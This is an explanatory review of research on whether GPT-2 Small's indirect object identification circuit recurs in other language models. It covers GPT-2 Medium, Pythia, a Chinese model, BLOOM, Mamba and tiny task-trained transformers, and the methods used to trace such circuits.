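# Whether the indirect object identification circuit of GPT-2 Small recurs in other language models

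## 2022: the circuit in GPT-2 Small and the question about other models

A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes a text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score. Training sets the numbers inside the model, so nobody wrote down how it computes those scores. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out by studying the internals of trained models. Researchers in the field usually explain a model's behaviour on a task by finding a circuit, a subset of the model's components and their connections that accounts for that behaviour.

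Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described the much-studied indirect object identification circuit, which completes a sentence with the right name in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2. To their knowledge, their work was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. It covers only one task in one model, so its wider value depends largely on universality, the hypothesis that different models trained on similar data learn the same features and circuits.

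### The task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the name that occurs only once. The natural next word here is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). The subject, "John", occurs twice, first at S1 and then at S2. The model makes its prediction at the last token, "to", which is labeled END. One simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

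Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, with the two names in either order, so that a model could not succeed by always picking the first. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of 3.56 means that the model gives the correct name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. GPT-2 Small scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

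### How the circuit works

GPT-2 Small is a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. It keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds to that vector. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The match between the head's query and each token's key determines which tokens it attends to, and its value determines what it copies. "9.6" means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero. MLP layers between the attention layers process each token's vector separately.

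Researchers can test what a head contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero is a poor replacement, because later components may rely on the head's average output. Wang and colleagues instead used the average over sentences from the same template with three different names, such as one in which Peter gives the drink. This average preserves the grammar but removes the information that a name is repeated. An average over the IOI sentences would have kept that information, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

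Ablation shows that a head matters but not which later components depend on it. To trace those dependencies, *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching, which changes the signal along one route only. The method first runs the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and records every head's output. It then reruns the original sentence with all heads frozen except the sending head, whose output is taken from the other version, and records the input the receiving component would get. A last run on the original sentence replaces only that component's input with the recorded one and measures the fall in logit difference. The method recomputes the MLP layers, so a signal that passes through an MLP still counts as a direct connection between two heads.

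"Interpretability in the Wild" traces the circuit backwards from the output, but the circuit is easier to follow forwards. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first. A longer route provides the same information. Previous token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went". Induction heads at the second "John" match it to this copied information and attend to "went". Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated sequences by raising the score of "B" after "A B … A". In this circuit, they help mark a name as repeated.

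S-inhibition heads carry the result to END. They attend from "to" back to the second "John", and their output enters the queries of the name mover heads, where it lowers attention to John. It contains two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from altered sentences, and fitted the results with

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *token*

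where each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when it points to the wrong name, and *token* is 0 when that signal comes from an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. With both signals reversed, the measured logit difference fell to −3.16, and the model preferred "John" about as firmly as it had preferred "Mary".

In the last step, the name mover heads at END put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" and raise the score of whatever name they attend to. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether these heads copy names in general by feeding them single names and checking whether each name came out among the five highest-scoring tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

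Two classes of head do not fit the simple rule. Negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way as name movers but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident and so limit the penalty when it is wrong. They found the second class, backup name mover heads, when they ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but did not test the idea.

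| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0; less sharply 0.10 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9; less sharply 5.8, 5.9 | S2 | the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies: IO, S1, S2 or a mixture |

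The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, but this count is inexact. *Interpretability in the Wild* acknowledges that its cut-off for backup heads was arbitrary, and the abstract of its conference version gives the count as 28.

### How much it explains

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In Wang and colleagues' test, which left the MLP layers in place, the 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference. This score is good, but the test is weak, because a reduced circuit of 13 heads did even better. The reduced circuit left out the negative and backup name movers and the less sharp heads. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

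"Interpretability in the Wild" therefore added a completeness test. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should affect both equally. It did when the heads were removed at random or one class at a time. But when a search looked for the combination that produced the largest gap between the circuit and the model, the gap rose to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The combinations it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them. Anyone who looks for "the IOI circuit" in another model is thus comparing that model with an account that is incomplete even for GPT-2 Small.

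The account did yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

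*Interpretability in the Wild* lists several things it leaves unexplained, including what makes the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and the effects of the MLP layers and of layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. It also does not explain how induction heads come to supply a position. The lack of an explanation for the MLP layers is a sizeable gap, because ablating the first one reverses the model's preference. Ablating any single later one does little, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

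They also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. As in GPT-2 Small, only a few heads affected the output directly. But some of those heads did not attend to IO and S as name movers do, which they took as a sign of more complex behaviour. They did not investigate further, but *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the circuit in that model.

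### Nanda's question

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had given feedback on the IOI paper, published a list of 200 open problems meant largely for newcomers to the field. He asked whether another model that learns this task also learns the same circuit, and proposed specific models to test.

The easiest models to test were five copies of GPT-2 Small trained by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021). They are problem 2.17 in Nanda's post and 2.18 in the later spreadsheet of the list. Stanford CRFM trained them with a codebase named Mistral, which is unrelated to the French company. Each has 124 million parameters and was trained for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They differ in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and other random parts of training.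 Nanda thought a beginner could do the problem in days or weeks, since Redwood's code should run on these models almost unchanged.

The five Stanford models share training data and a training recipe, so any difference between their circuits comes from the random seed. They differ from OpenAI's original in more than the seed. Stanford CRFM trained them on OpenWebText, an imitation of OpenAI's unreleased training text, and altered the attention computation to stop training runs from crashing. If all five had one circuit and the original had another, the seed would be unlikely to explain the difference.

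Nanda's other candidate was GPT-Neo (2.21 in the post, 2.22 in the spreadsheet), a model about the size of GPT-2 Small from the open research group EleutherAI. He wrote that it seemed to do IOI by composing MLP layers. Attention heads must still be involved, because only they can move information about "Mary" from the start of the sentence to its end. But the MLP layers could do much of what S-inhibition or duplicate token heads do in GPT-2 Small. Path patching between heads would tend to hide this, since the method treats MLPs as part of the connection. GPT-Neo could also be used to test the dropout hypothesis, because EleutherAI trained it without dropout. Backup heads in GPT-Neo would show that a model can acquire them in some other way.

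Jay Bailey's tracking sheet for the list, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, lists one informal Google document as existing work on the Stanford models and nothing on GPT-Neo. *Circuits in the wild*, a copy of the relevant part of the list on the website Coda, also has an entry for existing work on the Stanford models and none for GPT-Neo. The spreadsheet lists no work on a more controlled version of the question, which is to train a three-layer model without MLPs on IOI alone and see whether it arrives at the GPT-2 Small circuit. A missing entry means only that nobody reported any work to the list.

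### Four meanings of "the same circuit"

Nanda did not define "the same", and the answer depends heavily on the definition. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025) borrows from neuroscience, where researchers generalise across brains even though no two match cell for cell. He proposes that circuits in two models can correspond in function, in position, in their relations to other components, in when they develop during training, and in the geometry of their weights. For IOI, four meanings of "the same" cover most of what researchers have compared. Three are close to Trott's function, position and relations. The fourth, how many heads are involved and how much each contributes, is not on his list.

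If two models had literally the same circuit, the heads in it would have the same positions, and 9.9 would be a name mover in both. There is no reason to expect this of models trained separately. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so exchanging 9.6 and 9.9, weights included, would leave every prediction unchanged. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a post about his paper, Trott calls the index of a head within its layer arbitrary. The layer itself is not arbitrary, because a head can use only what earlier layers have produced. It therefore makes sense to ask whether name movers sit in late layers in every model, or two-thirds of the way up.

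Even that weaker regularity sometimes holds only approximately. Trott measured attention to the previous token, the behaviour that defines previous token heads, in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, another EleutherAI model family. This attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all of them. The positions of the heads varied considerably more than the timing, especially between sizes. Trott examined only attention patterns and did no ablations, so his results don't show whether the heads have the same function.

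In a looser sense, the circuit recurs if a second model has the same types of heads, wherever they are in the model. The second model has name movers, for example, if some of its heads attend from END to IO and raise the score of the name they attend to. Trott regards this kind of functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. On first inspection, GPT-2 Medium seemed to fall short of it.

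Having the same algorithm requires more than having the same types of heads, because the algorithm includes what the heads pass to one another. S-inhibition heads, for example, could transmit mainly a position in one model and mainly a name in another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that a model's algorithm often stays stable during training even as individual heads change. It is hard to decide how finely to describe the algorithm. "Discard the repeated name and output the other" fits almost any model that succeeds at IOI, including a GPT-Neo that relies on MLP layers, so a claim about mechanism has to specify the intermediate steps.

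Finally, two models might use the same types of heads and the same algorithm but differ in the number and relative weight of those heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found that GPT-2 Small needs three heads to carry the answer and each of the Stanford models needs two. These numbers are comparable because the study applied one procedure and one threshold to all six models. Counts from different studies are much harder to compare, since the circuits reported for GPT-2 Small alone have had 13, 26 and 28 heads.

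## 2023 to 2025: the circuit sought in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and other kinds of model

Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick describe the first full search for the circuit outside GPT-2 Small in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They wanted to know whether a model also uses its IOI heads for a second task, naming the colours of objects. GPT-2 Small does poorly on that task, so they turned to GPT-2 Medium and had to find the IOI circuit there first.

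### GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, twice the depth of GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 IOI sentences, it always scored the indirect object higher than the subject. Merullo and colleagues then used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from the output. Wang and colleagues had patched in signals from sentences with three random names, whereas Merullo's team changed only the giver, from "Robert gave a ring to" to "Matthew gave a ring to", so that the right answer switched from Matthew to Robert.

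Patching into the output revealed many name movers, including 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15. Patching into the queries of the name movers revealed three S-inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper labels 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others. Patching into the values of those three heads revealed induction and duplicate token heads.

Merullo and colleagues concluded that every component of the 2022 circuit was active in GPT-2 Medium. But their account of the steps includes no previous token heads or backup name movers, and they report no faithfulness score. The evidence is good that the main types of head recur and pass the same kind of information to one another, but it is less clear how much of the behaviour they account for.

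GPT-2 Medium's circuit differs from GPT-2 Small's mainly in head 19.1. GPT-2 Small's negative name movers attend to IO and lower its score, which makes the right answer less likely. Head 19.1 also lowers the score of whatever it attends to, but it attends only to S2, so it lowers the score of "Robert" and makes the right answer more likely. In path patching, it had a larger effect on the logit difference than any other head. Its queries depend mainly on heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which are mostly different from the heads that influence the name movers. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in what 16.0 and 18.2 attend to. GPT-2 Medium therefore has a second way to avoid predicting the repeated name, but only the last step of this mechanism is well understood.

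Head 19.1 affects the output directly but attends only to S2, so it may be one of the heads that did not behave like name movers in Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at this model.

OpenAI built both models to the same design and trained them on the same text, so this replication is weak evidence about models from other developers.

### Edge attribution patching

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and two colleagues looked for the circuit in the Pythia models. EleutherAI saved each Pythia model at 154 points during training on 300 billion tokens, so researchers can follow a circuit as it forms. Path patching tests one route at a time, which is too slow for this many checkpoints, so Tigges and colleagues used a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

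The method treats the model as a graph. Attention heads and MLP layers are the nodes, and an edge runs from each node to every later one that can read its output. The method compares a normal prompt with a corrupted one, in which "Mary gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to" and so reverses the right answer. For each edge from A to B, it estimates how much the model's performance would change if B received A's output from the corrupted prompt:

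score(A → B) ≈ (A's corrupted output − A's normal output) · (gradient at B's input)

The gradient is the rate at which performance changes as B's input changes. A few passes through the model give the gradients for every edge, and the number of passes does not grow with the model's size.

The estimate is exact only for very small changes. A single gradient would be misleading for a component that can be insensitive to a small change in its input but react strongly to a complete swap. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and the corrupted signal. Five to ten points are usually enough, according to *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024).

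Tigges and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of their scores and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges, up to 5% of the model's total, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried the corrupted signal. The 80% is not comparable with the 87% faithfulness of the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small, because Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with an average and left the MLP layers alone, whereas this test replaces single edges, including those of MLP layers, with signals that favour the wrong answer. Tigges and colleagues did not repeat the completeness test from 2022, which they considered too complex and computationally demanding.

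### The circuit in Pythia-160M

Edge attribution patching shows which connections matter but not what the heads do, so Tigges and colleagues also used path patching and scored each head on tests such as whether it copies names. In Pythia-160M, which like GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, they found a circuit of 14 heads at the end of training.

| Class | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M |
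|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | none named | 2.6 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | found | none |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others | 4.6, 4.11, 5.0 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 or 13.14 | 6.6, 7.2, 7.9 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 and others | 8.2, 8.10, 9.4, 10.7 |
| Lowers a name's score and hurts | 10.7, 11.10 | none named | 9.1, 9.5 |
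| Lowers a name's score and helps | none | 19.1 | 8.9 |

The classes of head appear in the same order in each model and at roughly the same relative depth. S-inhibition heads first appear 50 to 58% of the way up and name movers 58 to 75%. As expected, the exact positions differ. Head 10.7 copies names in Pythia-160M but suppresses them in GPT-2 Small. Head 7.9 is an S-inhibition head in both, presumably by chance.

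Pythia-160M has no duplicate token heads in its circuit, although the larger Pythia models do. Only its induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. When Tigges and colleagues removed the position signal from the S-inhibition heads and kept the name signal, the name movers attended less to the indirect object and more to the subject. Position therefore matters in Pythia too, but Tigges and colleagues do not report how much it matters relative to the name. Wang and colleagues did report this for GPT-2 Small.

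Head 8.9 is a copy suppression head. Such heads attend to earlier words that the model is already about to predict and lower those words' scores. In GPT-2 Small they hurt performance because they suppress the correct name. In Pythia, both names already have high scores when the signal reaches these heads, and the heads mainly lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong answer. Unlike the name movers, they do not use the output of the S-inhibition heads. Pythia-160M also has two heads that hurt performance, a negative name mover (9.1) and a second copy suppression head (9.5). When the researchers ablated the name movers, these two heads became less harmful, which partly made up for the loss.

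Helpful suppression is an important part of the circuit in both GPT-2 Medium and Pythia, where it bypasses the S-inhibition heads. The original circuit in GPT-2 Small has no similar mechanism, so GPT-2 Small may be the unusual model in this respect, even though researchers know its circuit best.

### Pythia from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

To compare model sizes and training checkpoints, Tigges and colleagues reduced the circuit to three steps and measured how much of each step the known types of head account for. For the first step, they calculated the share of all heads' direct effect on the output that comes from name movers and copy suppression heads. The second measure is the share of all heads' effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads, and the third is the share of all heads' effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate token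 heads.

They computed these shares for models with 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The first share was above 70% and the other two were generally above 50%. All three stayed fairly level through training once the circuit had formed. The paper plots the values for each model but doesn't list them, so comparing sizes more closely would require reading numbers off a graph.

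These results are good evidence that the same broad algorithm recurs across Pythia sizes, but the measures are lenient. A share of 50% means that heads of unknown type account for the other half of a step. The third measure counts any head with an above-average induction or duplicate token score. The first adds up the sizes of effects and ignores their direction, so it could be equally high whether a model's suppression heads help or hurt. All three compare heads only with other heads, so they can't show how much the MLP layers contribute.

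Individual heads were much less stable than these shares. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. At the end of training it was in the circuit as an induction head. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance did not drop. On another task, head 11.0 similarly took over from 5.9. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the model's ability to compensate for damaged heads contributes to these changes, but did not test this. Such changes are a further reason not to expect separately trained models to use the same heads.

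The timing was more regular. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size, while the model was learning the task or shortly before.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and the average number of nodes in the IOI circuit. Tigges and colleagues think this is because more heads share the same role in larger models. That is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it because it covers only five models. With so few, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in six. One of the five, Pythia-70M, never learns the task, and the averages include early checkpoints at which the other models could not yet do it either.

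The study is also limited by its small sample of 70 IOI prompts, compared with 1,000 in the GPT-2 Medium study. Circuit analysis of the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, required too much computation, so the study reports only their performance. All the models come from one family and share the same design and training data. The results therefore show that a circuit can persist across model sizes, but not whether it does so because of the task or because of the shared design and data.

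### English and Chinese

Changing the language of the training text is a more demanding test. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 Small with a distilled version of CPM, a model trained on Chinese. The two models have the same architecture but share no training text. The researchers used ChatGPT to translate the IOI templates and names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations.

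CPM does worse at the task than GPT-2 Small, ranking the correct name above the other in 84.5% of sentences, compared with 99.5%. The correct name was its top prediction in only 57.5%. Using path patching, Zhang and colleagues still found the same main steps in CPM, which has duplicate token and induction heads, an S-inhibition head (7.0) and name movers (8.9, 9.10 and 11.7). When they ablated 7.0, the name movers promoted both names instead of promoting the indirect object over the subject.

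No negative name movers were found in CPM. It has a copy suppression head instead, 11.2, which lowers the score of the repeated name and takes its information directly from the duplicate token heads. CPM is therefore another model in which helpful suppression bypasses the S-inhibition heads, and this one shares no training text with GPT-2.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, recording how often each head was strongly active on 50 English and 50 Chinese IOI sentences. The correlation between the two languages was 0.72, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. Path patching and tests of individual heads showed the same roles in both languages, and these roles matched those in GPT-2 Small. The comparison between languages shows that BLOOM reuses its heads, but the matches between GPT-2 Small and both BLOOM and CPM are more relevant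 to whether the circuit is universal.

In all these studies, researchers followed the 2022 procedure and looked for the types of head identified then. This makes the results easy to compare but also biases them towards agreement, since a step with no counterpart in GPT-2 Small is harder to recognise.

### Mamba, a model without attention heads

Mamba is a recurrent architecture and has no attention heads, so its IOI circuit cannot consist of the same parts. Instead, each layer moves information between tokens through a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few before it, and a hidden state, which carries information forward through the text. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a Mamba model with 48 layers and 370 million parameters that solved about 96% of their prompts. They found two-name prompts too easy to be informative, so most of their experiments used prompts that introduce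 three people and then have two of them give something to the third, whom the model must name.

Much of the computation passes through layer 39. In one experiment, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso stopped all layers from moving the relevant information between tokens. They then restored the most helpful layer at each step until accuracy was back to about 90%. Every set of restored layers included layers 39 and 15, and layer 39 was always restored first.

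The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name one token forward, and the layer then moves the information it has collected to the last token. The shift resembles what GPT-2 Small's previous token heads do, but nobody knows what it is for in Mamba. When the researchers subtracted a name's average representation at this layer and added another name's, the prediction changed as intended more than 95% of the time.

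The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions, but much less so between those and the last two, where the names appear for the second time. Some earlier layer must therefore process these later mentions differently. It might mark them as repeats, as GPT-2 Small does, or only as names in the second half of the prompt. It is still unknown how Mamba then finds the name missing from the second half. The circuit is too incomplete to show whether Mamba uses the same algorithm, but it shows that a model can do the task without any of the types of head in GPT-2 Small's circuit.

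### Models trained only on the task

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) shows that the task does not force a transformer to learn the GPT-2 Small circuit, so the task alone would not explain the circuit's recurrence in other models. Adhikari trained very small transformers without MLP layers only on a symbolic version of IOI. Each sequence consisted of two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker at which the model had to give the other name. There were six names and no ordinary words.

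A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names about half the probability. With two heads in that layer, and the same number of parameters, it was always right. The first head copies both names. The second mostly raises the correct name and lowers the repeated one. Added together, the outputs roughly cancel out for the repeated name:

(IO + S) + (IO − S) = 2 · IO

The match is only approximate because the second head also raises the correct name's score by itself. The two heads work in parallel, so neither can influence the other the way S-inhibition heads influence name movers.

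Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, in which the second head did depend on the first. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy, and removing it from the values lowered accuracy by 93 percentage points. The connection through the queries resembles the one between S-inhibition heads and name movers. The same task can therefore produce a circuit with or without such a connection, depending on how the two heads are arranged.

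This experiment is close to the controlled one on Nanda's list, which called for three layers. The setting is very artificial, with only 60 possible sequences, and the model saw all of them in every training step, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it can handle new names or longer sentences. But this one example does show that a transformer can solve this form of IOI without the GPT-2 Small circuit. The similarities among GPT-2, Pythia and CPM must then come from something else they share, such as having to predict ordinary text. Adhikari suggests that large models have more complicated circuits because they learn many tasks at once.

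### GPT-Neo

Nobody appears to have published a follow-up on GPT-Neo, the model in which Nanda suspected that MLP layers perform much of the computation. Pythia comes from the same research group, but the Pythia results do not settle whether Nanda was right, because the three measures leave out MLP layers. Edge attribution patching would suit this question better than path patching between heads, since it scores the connections to and from each MLP layer separately. Nanda also asked whether a model trained without dropout has backup name movers, and this remains unanswered for GPT-Neo.

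## 2023 to 2026: the same heads on other tasks and other prompts

The studies of GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and Mamba did not all use the same sentences. For Mamba, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso mostly used a version of the task with three people. If a single model's circuit changes with the wording, a difference between two models might come from the prompts, and researchers could compare models only on identical prompts. But the heads may also do the same job on many tasks. In that case, the models may share a general mechanism for choosing a word from the text, and IOI may be just one use of it.

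### Naming colours in GPT-2 Medium

The second task in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Colored Objects, tests this possibility. Each prompt contains a solved example and then a new question. In one question, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

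Path patching revealed a circuit much like the one for IOI. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, and the heads that copy the colour are mostly the ones that copy names in IOI. The circuits differ in the step between these two. In IOI, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the wrong word, whereas in Colored Objects three other heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) steer them towards the right one. Merullo and colleagues call these content gatherer heads, because they attend from the last token to the question and gather information about which object it concerns. Blocking their attention to the question lowered accuracy to 35%, roughly chance. Doing the same to random heads from those layers had no effect.

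The researchers took the top 2% of heads for each task, 32 heads in all, and found that 25 of them (78%) were in both circuits. Of the other seven, the three content gatherers are only in the colour circuit, and the three S-inhibition heads and head 19.1 are only in the IOI circuit.

Those last four heads do little for Colored Objects. The S-inhibition heads attend to all the colours without favouring the wrong ones, and head 19.1 attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is inactive. Merullo and colleagues therefore forced all four to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only 19.1 raised it to 78.1%.

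The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers had to know the answer to direct the heads to the wrong colours, and head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The response of the name movers is more informative because the researchers had not altered those heads. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers therefore works for colours as it does for names, which is good evidence that it is part of a general copying mechanism.

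Merullo and colleagues caution that they cannot measure overlap exactly, because researchers have no agreed rule for which heads belong to a circuit, and the 78% might change if they divided the circuits into different steps. As a check, they traced two more tasks in GPT-2 Medium. Only 3 of the 18 components it uses to complete a date range with a later year were also in the IOI circuit, as were only 4 of the 16 it uses to name capital cities. These shares are calculated slightly differently from the 78%, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

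The two tasks share fewer of their top heads in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task, five are the same in GPT-2 Large and none are in GPT-2 XL. But at least four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL act as movers on both tasks. Larger models may have enough heads to use different ones for each task, so the tasks could share a type of head without sharing individual heads. This part of the study was preliminary and covered only the last step of the circuit.

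### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small makes more errors when both names are repeated. It still does much better than chance, even though discarding every repeated name would leave it with no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and in a harder version also added "Mary sat on a bench". They then measured the logit difference in the full model and in the isolated 26-head circuit.

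| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | 26-head circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With two mentions, the full model still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John". The isolated circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain, and with three mentions its logit difference is more than twice the model's.

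Nainani and colleagues trace the circuit's high score to an artefact of how researchers isolate a circuit, which is to ablate every connection outside it. The 2022 circuit connects only the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, because no other name was repeated in the original prompts, so the ablation removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too. S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

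When the researchers restored the connections from the extra mentions of "Mary", the circuit's results came much closer to the model's. This added 10 connections to the original 110 for two mentions and 20 for three, but no new heads. The researchers only added to the old circuit, which makes a finding of reuse more likely. But they also repeated the path patching on the new prompts, and the same heads had the largest effects.

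It is less clear how the model selects one of two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to the second "John" even in the full model, but nobody has explained why. Both the model and the circuit also do better when "Mary" comes first, and previous token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first.

An informal test in August 2026 suggests that the role of the repeated name also matters. It used 128 pairs of sentences in which John and Mary went to a park, called "Mary Park" in one sentence and given an unrelated name in the other. The model preferred the correct name in 94.5% of the sentences with "Mary Park" and 95.4% of the others, and the logit difference was only 0.23 lower on average with "Mary Park". The duplicate token heads responded to the repeat, with over half of their attention going back to the first "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads still attended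 mainly to the second "John". Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it. The test recorded attention without ablating anything, so it can't show what directs the S-inhibition heads.

### A separate circuit for each prompt

Most methods average over many prompts, which hides any differences between them. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead trace a circuit for every prompt separately. Their method splits a head's attention score into separate channels. For a head that attends from "to" to "Mary", and leaving aside some details that vary between models, the score is

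score = Σₖ σₖ (x_to · uₖ)(vₖ · x_Mary)

where x_to and x_Mary are the model's running vectors at the two tokens. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strength σₖ of each channel k come from the head's weights. Each running vector is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the method can calculate how much each component contributes through each channel. It removes the most influential contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to "Mary", and treats those contributions as the signals that caused the attention. It then does the same for the heads that sent them. This takes a single run of the model and no altered prompt.

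Franco and colleagues applied it to 3,000 IOI prompts, with 15 wordings and both orders of the names, and grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups according to the prompt's wording. Neither pattern was clear in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google.

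The groups in GPT-2 Small share many heads but not all of the signals between those heads. Name mover 9.9 is in both typical circuits but receives very different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 makes 9.9 attend to that mark. When the indirect object comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from examples of text in which each signal was strong, so they are only suggestive, but the difference between the signals does not depend on them.

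In Pythia, the circuit for a prompt about two people "commuting to the station" closely matches the one for "working at the store", except that head 4.5 acts on the second "to" in the commuting prompt. This difference arises because "to the station" adds an extra "to", and the head apparently marks the second as the one that introduces the recipient.

The groups were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only which heads and MLP layers were present than when they also compared the connections and channels. GPT-2 Small therefore seems to have one IOI circuit if a circuit is defined as a set of heads, but at least two if it is defined by the signals the heads pass to one another. The method can't trace what causes an MLP layer to send a signal, so it might miss differences earlier in the model.

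*Query Circuits* (2025) also found a common core. It compared the circuits for one randomly chosen IOI prompt and several paraphrases of it with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts, limiting each circuit to 500 connections. All the circuits shared 66 connections. Another 23 were in every circuit except the one for the original prompt, so a circuit from a single prompt can miss connections that the model generally uses.

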